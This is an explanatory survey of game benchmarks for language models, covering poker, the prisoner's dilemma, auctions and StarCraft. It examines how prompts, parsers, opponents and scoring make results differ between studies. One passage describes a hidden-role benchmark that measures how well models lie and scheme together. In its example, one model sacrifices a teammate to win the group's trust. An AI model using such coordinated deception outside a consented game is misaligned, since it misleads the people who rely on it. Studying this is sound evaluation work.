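# Comparing AI agents in games: why benchmark results differ across studies

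## What happens when a language model plays a game for a benchmark?

A game benchmark for language models has a model play a game such as poker, chess, the prisoner's dilemma, a negotiation or a game of bluffing and accusation, usually many times, while a program keeps score. Dozens of these benchmarks exist. They often rank different systems first, even when the game is nominally the same, and much of this variation comes from the test designers' decisions. One hand of a very small card game can illustrate nearly all of those decisions.

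Researchers tested machines on games long before language models existed; IBM's Deep Blue at chess and DeepMind's AlphaGo at Go are famous examples. Games are practical tests partly because a program can apply their explicit rules and check the result, so nobody has to judge whether an answer was good. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogames* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses strategy board games for these reasons. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a technical report on a public platform at Google's Kaggle, argues that the alternatives are weak. Strong models now come close to full marks on fixed question sets, whose answers may have leaked into the training data, while human and machine judges are inconsistent and tend to favour long or flattering answers. A game also has an opponent who responds. Google's post announcing the platform, *Rethinking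 how we measure AI intelligence*, argues that games get harder as the opponent gets more intelligent, so the test has no upper limit on difficulty.

The drawback of that last property is that a win rate of 80% means little without the list of opponents, whereas a score of 80% on a fixed exam means the same thing next year. On leaked answers, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues argue that the depth of play rules out rote learning. This is plausible for the middle of a chess game, but much less so for a toy game whose solution has been in print since 1950.

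### Games, strategies and payoffs

That toy game is Kuhn poker, a form of poker that the mathematician Harold Kuhn devised to be small enough to solve by hand. The deck is a Jack, a Queen and a King. Two players each put one chip in the pot (the ante) and receive one card, and the third card stays hidden. The first player either checks, which adds nothing, or bets one chip. After a bet, the other player either calls by matching it or folds and gives up the pot. If the first player checks, the second may check or bet, and if the second bets, the first must call or fold. When nobody folds, the player with the higher card wins the pot. The winner gains one chip, or two after a called bet.

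In game theory, a game consists of players, rules for what each player can do and know at every point, and a final payoff for each player, here the number of chips won or lost. A strategy specifies an action, or probabilities over actions, for every situation a player could face. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts twelve such situations in Kuhn poker, six for each player. Each situation offers two actions, so a player has 2⁶ = 64 strategies that involve no chance, and can also use any random mixture of them.

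Kuhn poker is zero-sum, since one player's gain is the other's loss. It also has imperfect information, because neither player can see the other's card. Chess has perfect information, because both players can see the whole board. In mixed-motive games, the players' interests partly agree. The usual example is the prisoner's dilemma. In the version *GTBENCH* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives to models, each partner serves one year if both stay silent and two years if both testify. If only one testifies, that one goes free and the other serves three years.

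An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium is for both players to testify, although both would do better by staying silent. In every equilibrium of Kuhn poker, both players make some choices at random. The first player may bluff with the Jack at any rate from zero to one third, as long as the rest of their strategy matches that rate, while the second player has exactly one equilibrium strategy. When both play equilibrium strategies, the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand because they act first. Closeness to equilibrium is therefore a sensible standard for two-player poker, where it protects a player against any opponent, but a doubtful one for the prisoner's dilemma.

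### The model and what surrounds it

A language model by itself continues text. It cannot access a deck or place a bet, so a benchmark needs more software. Here "model" means the trained language model alone, identified by its exact version. The harness, sometimes called a scaffold, is the software around the model that builds its prompts, keeps its memory, runs its tools, reads its answers and decides on retries. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026), a study of medical systems, defines a harness as three procedures, and this definition also applies to games: one selects the model's input, one carries out its action and updates the record, and one decides when to stop.

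An agent is a complete player. Wang and colleagues define it as a pair of one model and one harness, and *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) gives the same definition. In games, the term must also cover search programs, trained policies and humans, because any of them can be another player. An agent framework is a reusable method or library for building harnesses, such as one that adds planning or a memory of earlier games. The environment is the program that holds the state of the game, shows each player what it may see, applies the rules and returns the result.

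The borders between these parts are not fixed. Google uses "harness" for software that connects a model to a game and also enforces the rules, whereas Zhang and colleagues leave rule enforcement to the game engine. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) describes a system with two layers between the game and the player. The first translates the game for every kind of player, and the second turns that translation into text for language models only.

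### One decision, from the deal to the score

Suppose the model acts second and holds the Jack, and its opponent has just checked. Checking back loses one chip for certain, since the Jack is the lowest card. Betting is a bluff, which wins one chip if the opponent folds and loses two if the opponent calls. If the opponent folds with probability f, the bet is worth f − 2(1 − f) = 3f − 2 chips, which is more than −1 when f is above one third. An opponent at equilibrium folds a third of the time, so neither action is better, and the equilibrium strategy bets one time in three. Against other opponents, the better action depends on how often they fold.

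The game runs in an environment. The one in *MINDGAMES* (2026), a live competition, is typical. A simulator tracks the full game state, including hidden information. It sends a text to the player whose turn it is, receives a text in reply, and gives rewards only at the end. The simulator comes from *TextArena* (2025), a library of more than fifty text games. The benchmark's author chooses the version of the rules, the number of hands and the seating plan beforehand. Lou and colleagues list five versions of Kuhn poker in TextArena alone. *EpiAgent* (2026) fixes Agent 1 as the first player, so between equilibrium players that agent loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand unless the agents also trade places. Duan and colleagues gave each side the first turn in 25 of 50 matches. In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026), which used larger poker games, Dai, Lin and colleagues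 also replayed the same 50 deals with the seats switched, so that good cards helped both sides equally.

Next, the harness turns the game state into something the model can read. The prompt used by Duan and colleagues lists the three cards in the game, the model's own card, the moves so far and two actions, "Bet" and "Pass". It leaves out the ante and the bet size, so a model that did not already know the game could not work out the one-third threshold. The prompt in *Game Reasoning Arena* (Cipolina-Kun, Nezhurina and Jitsev, 2025) includes the pot and the player's own contribution, and it numbers the legal actions. *VS-Bench* (2025) shows the card and the chips as a picture, and *Skill Issue* (2026) includes a French version of the rules.

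The way a prompt presents a game can change how models rank, even when the rules stay the same. *MEMO* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five prompts for Kuhn poker that had the same rules but different settings, among them a gladiators' arena, a spy mission and a friendly game night. Six models played a round robin under each prompt, and their ranking often reversed from one prompt to another.

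Researchers choose which version of the model answers and whether it may reason first. Cipolina-Kun and colleagues ask for the reasoning before the action, while the simplest agent of Duan and colleagues must reply without explanation. A less obvious choice is the sampling temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary between runs. Temperature matters in a game where good play means betting one time in three. Duan and colleagues set it to 0.2, Xie and colleagues set it to 1.0, and Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues kept each provider's default.

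A parser, part of the harness, now looks for an action in the reply. Sometimes it finds none, or finds an illegal one, and the author needs a policy for that:

- Duan and colleagues count only matches in which every move was legal, and play on until they have 50.
- In the poker of Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues, a second illegal action in a row becomes a check, or a fold if there is a bet to answer. In their chess, the model loses the game after four failed attempts.
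- Zhang and colleagues switched off both retries and substitute actions in the main part of their board-game study.

If the model with the Jack gave a garbled reply, the first policy would leave it out of the record, while the poker rule would force a check, and the model would lose the showdown and a chip. Such failures can largely determine a result. Lou and colleagues report that illegal moves accounted for 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses in Kaggle's 2025 chess competition, so its score there largely measures how well it kept to the rules.

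If the parser finds a legal bet, the rules engine adds a chip to the pot, bringing it to three, and passes the turn. Several benchmarks share a rules engine. Duan and colleagues and Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, for example, both build on OpenSpiel, an open-source game library from Google DeepMind. A shared engine standardizes how the cards and chips work, but each team still chooses its own prompt, parser and policy on errors.

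The opponent, which the benchmark's author also chooses, then replies. It may be another language model, a program that picks moves at random, a search program or an equilibrium solver. Bluffing with the Jack loses two chips every time against a player that always calls, but is profitable against one that folds too often. A different approach is to measure a strategy's exploitability, which is how much the best possible opponent could win from it. The author also decides what the players may learn about each other. In the Texas hold'em matches of Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues, each model sees the full history of a 100-hand session, including both players' private cards after every hand, so that it has a chance to adapt. Traditional computer poker contests largely treated each hand as independent.

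Here the opponent folds, and the environment records +1 for the model and −1 for the opponent. Benchmark designers also choose how to turn this result into a score. Duan and colleagues count every win as one point, whatever its size, while Dai and colleagues count chips. *EpiAgent* uses the chips left after five rounds, and in the TextArena version that Xie and colleagues used, the player with more chips after three rounds wins. The same play can score differently under these rules. For example, an agent that wins three hands by one chip each and loses two hands by two chips each is ahead on wins but behind on chips. The three-round format also changes the strategy, because an agent two chips ahead before the last hand can fold and still win.

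Finally, researchers combine the results of many games into one number. For Kuhn poker, the measure used by Duan and colleagues amounts to wins minus losses, divided by matches. Other studies report an average win rate, chips per hundred hands, or a rating fitted to all the results at once. The number of games matters as much as the formula. In Kuhn poker between two equilibrium players, where the first never bluffs, the result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 1.2 chips. After 50 hands, the standard error of the average is about 0.17 chips, three times the seat advantage of 1/18. Reducing the error to half that advantage takes roughly 1,800 hands. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues played 20,000 hands for each pair of models, in a form of poker with much larger swings.

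### Which model, which framework or which agent?

Two studies can make all these choices carefully and still not be comparable, because they were designed to answer different questions. One such question is which model is best. To answer it, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues give every model the same text harness for a given game, with no tools, and have the models play each other. Their chess ratings, for models available in February 2026, range from 1325 for Gemini 3 Pro Preview to 122 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The gap is large enough to take seriously, but it was measured in a harness that does not list the legal moves. Listing them might well help the weaker models more.

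A study of agent frameworks instead keeps the model fixed and changes the setup around it. Xie and colleagues did this with GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model. In Kuhn poker, it won 39.1% of its games with TextArena's default prompt, 46.5% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and 55.6% with their own framework, which collects lessons from practice games. TextGrad, an existing method for rewriting prompts, also reached 55.6%. These results don't show whether GPT-4o-mini is a good poker player by other standards, and a framework that helps a weak model may do little for a strong one.

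Someone choosing a system to use probably cares most about which complete agent, model and harness together, is best. Zhang and colleagues entered twelve agents, built from nine models and four harnesses, in ten board games with three players each, and scored them by the share of opponents they finished ahead of. Qwen3.8-Max averaged 70.2% in the Qwen Code harness and 58.3% in OpenCode, while DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 60.4% in the DSH harness and 54.2% in OpenCode. Comparing DeepSeek's model in DSH with Qwen's in OpenCode puts DeepSeek ahead by 2.1 points, but comparing both in OpenCode puts Qwen ahead by 4.1. Both gaps are small for the number of matches. For the two leading agents in the study, the 95% interval on their difference reaches about nine points either way. Even with far more matches, a ranking of complete agents would not by itself show how much of an agent's score came from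 its model and how much from its harness.

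## Which game benchmarks exist, and what does each score?

Benchmark designers also decide what counts as playing well. Most of the benchmarks below are presented as tests of strategic reasoning or decision-making, but they record different things, such as wins, money, days survived or distance from a textbook answer. New suites have appeared every year since 2023, and three early ones already differ in what they measure.

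### Three early designs

*AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 models on eight tasks, only one of which was a contest against an opponent. The others included operating a Linux computer, querying a database, solving riddles and shopping online. The contest was Aquawar, a card game from a student programming competition at Tsinghua University. Each player commands four fish, each with 400 health points and its own abilities. Each turn, a player picks a living fish and either makes a normal attack or uses the fish's skill. Whoever has more fish alive at the end wins. In one version the players also guess which fish they are facing, and a correct guess takes 50 health points from every enemy fish. *AgentBench* averaged the results of the versions with and without guessing.

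Models played against a simple program, and the test set contained only 20 games. A model lost the game if it failed to give a legal reply in five attempts on a single turn. Liu and colleagues give the win rate as the measure in their main text, but their appendix defines the score as 0.7 times the win rate plus 0.3 times the damage rate, which compares the damage dealt with total health. A model that lost every game could therefore still score close to 30 out of 100 if it dealt enough damage. Across all models, 38.5% of the card games ended because a reply broke the required format, and another 10.2% because the action was illegal.

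To get one number per model, Liu and colleagues divided each task score by the average score of all 27 models on that task, then averaged the eight results. GPT-4's 74.5 in the card game Aquawar, where the average was 12.0, became 6.2, and its 61.1 in web shopping, where the average was 30.7, became 2.0. The eight results average 4.01, which is GPT-4's published overall score. This method stops easy tasks from dominating the total, as intended, but it also makes one extra point on the riddles, where the average was 3.5, move the total almost nine times as much as one extra point in web shopping. The overall score is therefore a poor guide to how well a model plays Aquawar. Llama-2-13B was the best open model at Aquawar, with 26.4, but CodeLlama-34B beat it overall by 0.96 to 0.77 despite scoring only 8.4 at Aquawar.

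Duan and colleagues built GTBench entirely from ten games. Four have no hidden information and no chance: tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, Nim (taking objects from piles) and Breakthrough (racing pieces across a board). The other six are Kuhn poker, liar's dice, a blind auction, a negotiation, the dice game Pig and a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In most games, language models played against Monte Carlo tree search, a conventional program that simulated 1,000 continuations before choosing each move. In the prisoner's dilemma, they played against tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last action. The models also played against a random player and each other.

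Their score, the normalized relative advantage, compares the totals A and B that two players earn over all their matches:

relative advantage = (A − B) / (A + B)

In a zero-sum game, a win earns 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0, so 30 wins and 20 losses give 10/50, or 0.2. In other games, A and B are the total rewards. The result always lies between −1 and 1. In mixed-motive games, the formula can show that one player exploited another, but not that they cooperated. Two prisoners who stay silent in every round earn the same as each other, as do two who testify in every round, so both pairs score zero even though the silent pair is much better off.

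Every model scored about −1 against tree search in the four games without chance or hidden information, so these matches did not show which models were stronger. To compare models, Duan and colleagues had each one play GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4 averaged 0.13, Llama-3-70B 0.04 and Llama-2-70B −0.20.

*ALYMPICS* (Mao, Cai and colleagues, 2023) introduces a new game in which five residents of a town have to survive a 20-day drought. Each starts with 8 of a possible 10 health points. Every day the players learn how much water is available, and each submits one sealed bid for a full day's need. The water goes to the highest bidders until the remainder cannot meet anyone's need. Players who get water gain 2 health points, while those who go without lose 1 point on the first dry day, 2 on the second, and so on. Someone who never gets water runs out of points and dies on the fourth day.

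The players deliberately have unequal water needs and salaries. Alex needs 8 units of water and earns $70 a day, while Eric needs 12 and earns $120. Together the five players need 50 units, but in the harshest setting the daily supply is between 10 and 20, so at most two can get the water they need on any day. Mao and colleagues ran each setting ten times and reported how often each player survived. In the harshest setting, the two lowest-paid players, Alex and Bob, each survived one of the ten runs.

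GPT-4 played all five residents, so these survival rates reflect differences between the seats, not the model's ability. This suited Mao and colleagues, who wanted to simulate people and study the auction. Anyone using the game to compare models would have to rotate them through the seats. They would also have to decide what to tell each one, because giving the same model a profession and a personality changed who survived. Another complication is that the printed template for the daily results lists water needs of 8 to 25 units, while the rules give 8 to 12.

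Mao and colleagues also collected subjective ratings from the same matches. Ten people played the game, rated their own play from 1 to 5, and then rated GPT-4's. They rated GPT-4 higher than themselves for long-term planning (3.88 against 3.40) but lower for adaptability (3.42 against 3.70).

### Target strategies and lesser-known games

*Competing Large Language Models in Multi-Agent Gaming Environments* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced GAMA-Bench, which scores players' choices against a correct answer, unlike the benchmarks above. Each of its eight games has ten players, all copies of the same model, and most games last 20 rounds. For each game, Huang and colleagues chose a target based on game theory, measured how far the group's behaviour was from it, and rescaled the result so that 100 is best. The overall score is the average over the eight games. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored highest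 of the 13 models, with 69.8.

The public goods game shows how this works. In every round each player has 20 tokens and secretly puts some of them in a common pot. The game doubles the pot and divides it equally among the ten players. A contributed token therefore returns only 0.2 tokens to its owner, and the equilibrium is to contribute nothing. The score is

100 × (20 − average contribution) / 20

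If all ten players keep all their tokens, they score a perfect 100 and finish the round with 20 each. If all ten contribute everything, they score 0 but finish with 40 each.

A model can also score well against a target like this for the wrong reason. In the diner's dilemma, ten people split a restaurant bill equally, and the equilibrium is for everyone to order the expensive dish, since the others pay most of its price. GPT-4 Turbo scored 89.2 in the public goods game and 0.9 in the diner's dilemma, although the selfish choice is the target in both. Huang and colleagues attribute both scores to the model's caution about spending money. If they are right, the 89.2 is weak evidence that GPT-4 Turbo had worked out the equilibrium.

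Costarelli, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *GAMEBENCH*, did without targets and fitted ratings to match results. They chose nine board, card and party games, including Hive, Santorini, Codenames and Sea Battle, and excluded games with published strategy guides or online forums about how to improve. The players were GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, with and without added reasoning methods, plus a random player and a human. The ratings come from a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each player one strength β and predicts that player i beats player j with probability

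e^βi / (e^βi + e^βj)

Costarelli and colleagues randomly resampled the matches 10,000 times, giving each game equal weight, and averaged the fitted strengths. The human came first at 1.76, followed by GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning at 0.16. Plain GPT-4 came last at −0.89, below the random player's −0.50, which implies it would beat random play only about 40% of the time.

That result seems to reflect the averaging more than GPT-4's ability. Costarelli and colleagues blame it mostly on Sea Battle, where they write that GPT-4 lost every match. But their tables give GPT-4 an average score of 0.20 in Sea Battle and 0.00 in *Air, Land, Sea*, where its rating was −7.38. Whichever game was responsible, they are right that a disastrous result in one game had too much influence on the overall rating.

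### Later suites

*LLMARENA*, from 2024, combines several kinds of score. Four of its seven games produce a TrueSkill rating, which, like Elo, rises more after a win over a strong opponent. In Undercover, a party game about spotting the player with a different secret word, the score is the model's win rate against four copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo. In a sealed-bid auction, the score is the average profit. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, two copies of the same model play as partners, and the score is their average joint reward. The suite normalizes each score and averages all seven. GPT-4 has 100 in every column and overall, which means it was the best of the 14 models tested, not that it played any game perfectly.

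*DSGBench* (2025) uses an even more elaborate formula that rescales each metric between a theoretical minimum and maximum, then applies separate weights to metrics and capabilities, along with an adjustment factor for each capability. Different weights could produce a different total from the same games.

Other benchmarks score individual decisions. For rock-paper-scissors, *SmartPlay* (2023) counts how often the model picks the optimal action. This only makes sense if the opponent's choices are predictable, since all three actions are equally good against a perfectly random opponent.

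*GAMEBoT* (Lin, Roberts and colleagues, 2025) divides each decision into two or three smaller questions whose answers a program can check. In Surround, where two players each try to trap the other with a growing line, the model must list the contents of the neighbouring cells, then the possible moves, then whether each move leads to a path of at least ten empty cells. *GAMEBoT* scores the accuracy of these answers as well as the game's result. This can separate a lucky win from a sound one, at least on the points the questions cover. GPT-4o scored only 0.52 out of 1 on the smaller questions.

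Cipolina-Kun and colleagues record rewards, illegal moves and the share of moves that match an optimal policy. They also classify the models' explanations by keyword, counting "block" or "prevent" as a sign of defensive reasoning. Their published results are mostly about these types of explanation, which describe what a model wrote and may not reflect how it chose its move.

By 2025 there were also broad platforms such as TextArena and LLMsPark, which ranks models on classic problems from game theory.

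In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, Patel (2026) ran 386 team matches of Blood on the Clocktower, a game of hidden roles similar to Werewolf, for about $20,000. In each match, copies of one model made up the good team and copies of another made up the evil team. The evil players know one another, while the good players don't know who is on which side. Every day the group votes on someone to execute, and every night the evil leader, the Demon, kills a player. The good team wins by executing the Demon. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, came first, about 430 Elo points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. With a gap that size, GPT-6 Astra would be expected to win 92% of their games.

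### Models that write the player

In all the benchmarks so far, the model chooses every move. In another kind, the model writes a program and the program plays.

*StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026) gave each of ten models one hour to write a bot for the strategy game StarCraft: Brood War. During the hour, a model could compile its code, run practice games against bots of various strengths and read summaries of those games. When the hour ended, the harness collected whatever code existed. Each model did this five times, and the resulting 50 bots joined nine competitive bots written by people and three demonstration bots. Each pair of entrants played six games.

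McPheeters fitted Elo ratings to all the games, averaged the ratings of each model's five bots, and used that average to calculate an expected win rate against the twelve bots that none of the tested models wrote. On the final scale, the weakest demonstration bot scores 0 and Stardust, the strongest human-written bot, scores 100. These scores are easier to interpret than most ratings because the same twelve bots can be used again next year. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were practically tied for first place.

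CodeClash, a benchmark from 2025, extends the idea to tournaments of several rounds, and the models revise their code between rounds.

This kind of score depends heavily on programming. A model may understand StarCraft well and still lose because of a bug, while one far too slow to play in real time can write a fast program. McPheeters reports strong correlations between StarSkirmish scores and four public coding benchmarks, though each comparison includes at most ten models. The correlations suggest that StarSkirmish largely measures the ability to write and improve code. A good result therefore gives only weak evidence about how the same model would bid in an auction or bluff at poker, and vice versa.

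### Twelve designs compared

| Benchmark | Games | Players | Opponents | What it scores | How it aggregates | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentBench, Liu and colleagues, 2023 | Aquawar, among eight tasks | 2 | A simple program | Win rate and damage | Task scores divided by the average of 27 models, then averaged | Code and development set; test set withheld |
| *SmartPlay*, 2023 | Six, including rock-paper-scissors and Minecraft | 1 | The environment | Optimal actions, disks moved or achievements, depending on the game | One score per game | Code |
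| Alympics, Mao and colleagues, 2023 | Water auction | 5 | Copies of GPT-4 | Survival | Share of ten runs survived | Code, prompts, graphs of sample runs |
| GTBench, Duan and colleagues, 2024 | Ten | 2 | Tree search, tit-for-tat, random play, other models | Wins or rewards, relative to the opponent | Relative advantage; Elo for some games | Code and leaderboard |
| *LLMARENA*, 2024 | Seven | 2, or 5 in Undercover | Other models; a copy as partner in Hanabi | Rating, win rate or reward | Normalized by game, then averaged | Code and data promised |
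| GameBench, Costarelli and colleagues, 2024 | Nine lesser-known games | 2 or more | Other agents, random play, a human | Match results | Bradley–Terry ratings | Code and summaries by pair |
| GAMA-Bench, Huang and colleagues, 2025 | Eight | 10 | Copies of the same model | Distance from a target strategy | Rescaled to 0–100, then averaged | Code and experimental results |
| TextArena, 2025 | More than fifty | 1 or more | Other models, humans | Match results | TrueSkill ratings | Code |
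| GAMEBoT, Lin and colleagues, 2025 | Eight | 2 | Other models, random play | Results and intermediate answers | Share of maximum reward; average accuracy | Prompts and project page |
| Game Reasoning Arena, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2025 | Board, card and matrix games | Mostly 2 | Other models, random play, humans | Rewards, optimal moves, errors, types of explanation | Averages by game | Code |
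| StarSkirmish, McPheeters, 2026 | StarCraft, through a program | 2 | Other models' bots, twelve reference bots | Wins | Elo, converted to a 0–100 scale | Standings |
| Blood on the Clocktower, Patel, 2026 | One | Two teams | Copies of another model | Team wins | Elo | Excerpts from matches |

The last column matters because a complete record of every match would let other researchers score the same play differently, for example by profits instead of wins. Most of the entries are code, which lets researchers run new matches but not recover the old ones. This becomes a serious problem once a provider withdraws a model. Even a well-documented benchmark can be hard to repeat exactly. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026), an audit, gave AgentBench its highest mark among agent benchmarks. The audit found that AgentBench had published its task weights and temperature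 setting, but found no identifier for the exact software image of its environments and no report of costs.

### One phrase, several quantities

"Strategic reasoning" in these benchmarks can mean making a profit, winning, playing close to an equilibrium, surviving, or cooperating. These goals often coincide in two-player zero-sum games, but in other games an agent can achieve one and completely fail at another.

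Both GAMA-Bench and LLMArena include a first-price sealed-bid auction, in which the highest bidder wins the item and pays what they bid. GAMA-Bench scores the average of (value − bid) / value, multiplied by 100, on the reasoning that a sensible bidder offers less than the item is worth. LLMArena scores the average profit, which is the value minus the bid for the winner and zero for the loser.

GAMA-Bench and LLMArena can rank the same two auction strategies in opposite orders. A model that always bids zero scores 100 in GAMA-Bench, the highest possible score, but in LLMArena it loses to any opponent who bids a positive amount, so its profit is zero. A model that always bids half of the item's value scores 50 in GAMA-Bench but can make a profit in LLMArena. Suppose it faces one opponent who also bids half, and the two bidders' values are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 100. When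 the model's value is v, it wins with probability v/100 and gains v/2 if it wins, so its average profit is about 16.7 per auction. Bidding half is also the equilibrium under these assumptions.

With ten bidders, as in GAMA-Bench, the gap is larger. The standard equilibrium for evenly spread values is to bid nine tenths of the value, because more rivals make it riskier to bid low. That strategy would score 10 out of 100. Llama-3.1-8B has the best auction score in the study, 37.1, and GPT-3.5 has 13.0, so ranking them by closeness to this equilibrium would reverse their order. The equilibrium bid is not necessarily the most profitable against real opponents, since bidding low may be sensible if the other nine players do the same. But the scoring formula ignores the other players' bids and who wins.

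Cooperation can also conflict with equilibrium play. Duan and colleagues measured regret in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which is how much more a player could have earned with a different strategy. GPT-4 had higher regret than CodeLlama-34B because it stayed silent more often, even though the two players earn the most in total when both stay silent. A benchmark that scored joint reward would credit GPT-4 for staying silent.

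In GAMA-Bench's diner's dilemma, asking GPT-3.5 to think step by step raised its score from 4.0 to 82.5. The copies of GPT-3.5 playing the game switched from mostly ordering the cheap dish to mostly ordering the expensive one. With the prices and values Huang and colleagues used, each diner gains 5 when everyone orders the cheap dish and nothing when everyone orders the expensive one. So the improvement in strategic reasoning, as the benchmark defines it, made the group worse off. Whether it's an improvement in any other sense depends on what the model is for, since an assistant bargaining for one client should probably behave differently here from one coordinating a team.

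Scoring survival can also give a different result from scoring wins. In one of Patel's matches, a member of GPT-6 Astra's evil team suggested that the Demon publicly accuse it. The good players executed that teammate, confirmed that it had been evil, and trusted the Demon for the rest of the game, which evil won. The match counts as a win for GPT-6 Astra, but a score like the one in Alympics, which records whether each player is alive at the end, would count the executed player as a failure.

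Closeness to equilibrium can be measured in more than one way. Cipolina-Kun and colleagues count the moves that match an equilibrium or optimal policy. This works well for tic-tac-toe, where one can list the best moves in each position, but less well for the Jack in Kuhn poker, where the equilibrium strategy mixes bluffs and checks. A player who always bluffs with the Jack makes an acceptable move each time but still has a bad strategy. To detect this, a benchmark has to estimate how often the player bluffs over many hands or calculate the strategy's exploitability.

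### Why researchers keep building new suites

Authors usually justify a new suite by what earlier ones lack, and the most common complaint is that models may have seen the test during training. To address this, Mao and colleagues invented a game, Costarelli and colleagues looked for obscure ones, and Huang and colleagues kept the classic games but made their settings adjustable. *LLMARENA* and Lin and colleagues rely on live play to produce new positions.

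Some of these solutions are more convincing than others. Costarelli and colleagues found that GPT-4 already knew the rules of their games, and they couldn't tell whether it had also read strategy advice. Lin and colleagues include tic-tac-toe, which by their count has only 5,478 states, so new positions soon run out. Adjustable settings seem more useful because they can show whether a model is responding to the rules. When Huang and colleagues changed the public goods game so that all contributed tokens were lost, GPT-3.5 kept contributing. It scored 42.0 in that version and 41.3 in the normal one, where the pot doubles.

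The other recurring complaint is about coverage. Liu and colleagues wanted a wider range of tasks than earlier benchmarks, most of which used a single environment. Costarelli and colleagues then objected that suites such as AgentBench and SmartPlay don't involve interaction with other agents. This is slightly overstated, because AgentBench includes Aquawar, a game against an opponent, though that opponent is only a simple program. Huang and colleagues wanted more than two players. Duan and colleagues worried that in games based on conversation, a model's skill with language could hide weak reasoning. Patel, by contrast, wanted a game full of conversation, because Patel knew of no other benchmark that clearly showed how well models scheme together and detect each other's schemes. Lin and colleagues objected to scoring only the final result, since a model can win with nonsensical reasoning.

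Most of these criticisms are fair, but researchers have usually responded by starting a new suite, with new prompts and opponents, instead of extending an old one, so the results don't accumulate. For example, tic-tac-toe appears in GTBench, LLMArena, GAMEBoT and Game Reasoning Arena. GTBench and GAMEBoT even score it with equivalent formulas, wins minus losses divided by the number of matches, but their scores aren't comparable. GAMEBoT put advice from human experts in the prompt and had each model play 20 matches against every other model. GTBench gave general instructions on how to reason, with no strategy for the particular game, and measured most models against GPT-3.5 Turbo.

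## When two studies name the same game, is it the same test?

Two studies that name the same game usually don't run the same test. Tic-tac-toe has the same rules everywhere, but the prisoner's dilemma varies much more. The name covers any game in which each player earns more by defecting (testifying, in the usual story) than by cooperating, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Researchers still have to choose the payoffs, how often the players meet, whether they know when the game ends, whether they can talk, and what story surrounds the choice. Four studies made these choices differently, and the three that tested GPT-4 in the two-player game described the model in ways that seem to conflict.

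### Four versions of the prisoner's dilemma

In GTBench, Duan and colleagues kept the traditional story of two prisoners who testify or stay silent. The prompt lists what happened in earlier rounds but doesn't give the number of rounds or mention that the game will end. The system prompt, which is the same for all ten games in the suite, describes the model as a powerful gaming agent who can "beat the user". The other player is called a "partner" in the rules and an "opponent" in the record of past rounds.

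*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) presents the game without the story. Players earn 8 points each if both cooperate and 5 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 10 and the cooperator earns nothing. The options have neutral labels, F and J, and the players know there will be ten rounds. Each model answers with a single token, so it can't reason in writing first. Five models play each other and three simple programs, including one that defects in the first round and cooperates in every later round.

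In *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure*, Lorè and Heydari (2024) were mainly interested in the story around the game. They wrote five settings: a summit between two national leaders, a meeting of two chief executives, a conference on environmental commitments, a talk between colleagues who want the same promotion, and a conversation between friends. They combined each setting with four games and ran every combination 300 times on each of three models. The players meet only once, so none of the games is iterated. The preprint, *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (2023), quotes replies in which the models work through the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma: 5 each if both cooperate, 3 each if both defect, and 10 for the defector and 2 for the cooperator if only one defects.

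The version in the *MINDGAMES* competition has three players and five rounds. In each round, the players exchange public messages, and then each one chooses separately whether to cooperate with or defect against each opponent. The payoffs for each pair are 3, 1, 5 and 0, in the same order as above. The player with the highest total at the end, or everyone tied for it, receives a reward of +1, and everyone else receives −1.

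| Study | Players and rounds | Both cooperate / both defect / lone defector / lone cooperator | Do players know the end? | Messages | Setting | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | 2 players, repeated | 1 / 2 / 0 / 3 years in prison | No | None | Prison | Reward relative to the opponent; regret |
| Akata and colleagues | 2 players, 10 rounds | 8 / 5 / 10 / 0 points | Yes | None | Neutral labels | Own points; rate of defection |
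| Lorè and Heydari | 2 players, 1 round | 5 / 3 / 10 / 2 points | Yes | None | Five stories | Rate of cooperation |
| *MINDGAMES* | 3 players, 5 rounds | 3 / 1 / 5 / 0 points per pair | Yes | Public, every round | Plain rules | Highest total wins |

The winning rule in the three-player version changes the game more than the third player or the messages do. Only the order of the players' totals counts, so all three tie and win whether they all cooperate throughout and finish with 30 points each or all defect throughout and finish with 10 each.

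Two players can still get ahead of the third by cooperating with each other. If every other choice is to defect, the two allies each earn 3 + 1 = 4 points per round, and the third player earns 1 + 1 = 2. Constant defection, which is the equilibrium strategy in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma with a known end, therefore loses to an alliance. This may be why one entry from the team RLGaming, whose fine-tuned agents tended towards constant defection, won only 1.9% of its 257 games in the final stage. The best small model, from the team In2AI, won 97.9% of its 195 games.

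### Is GPT-4 generous or selfish?

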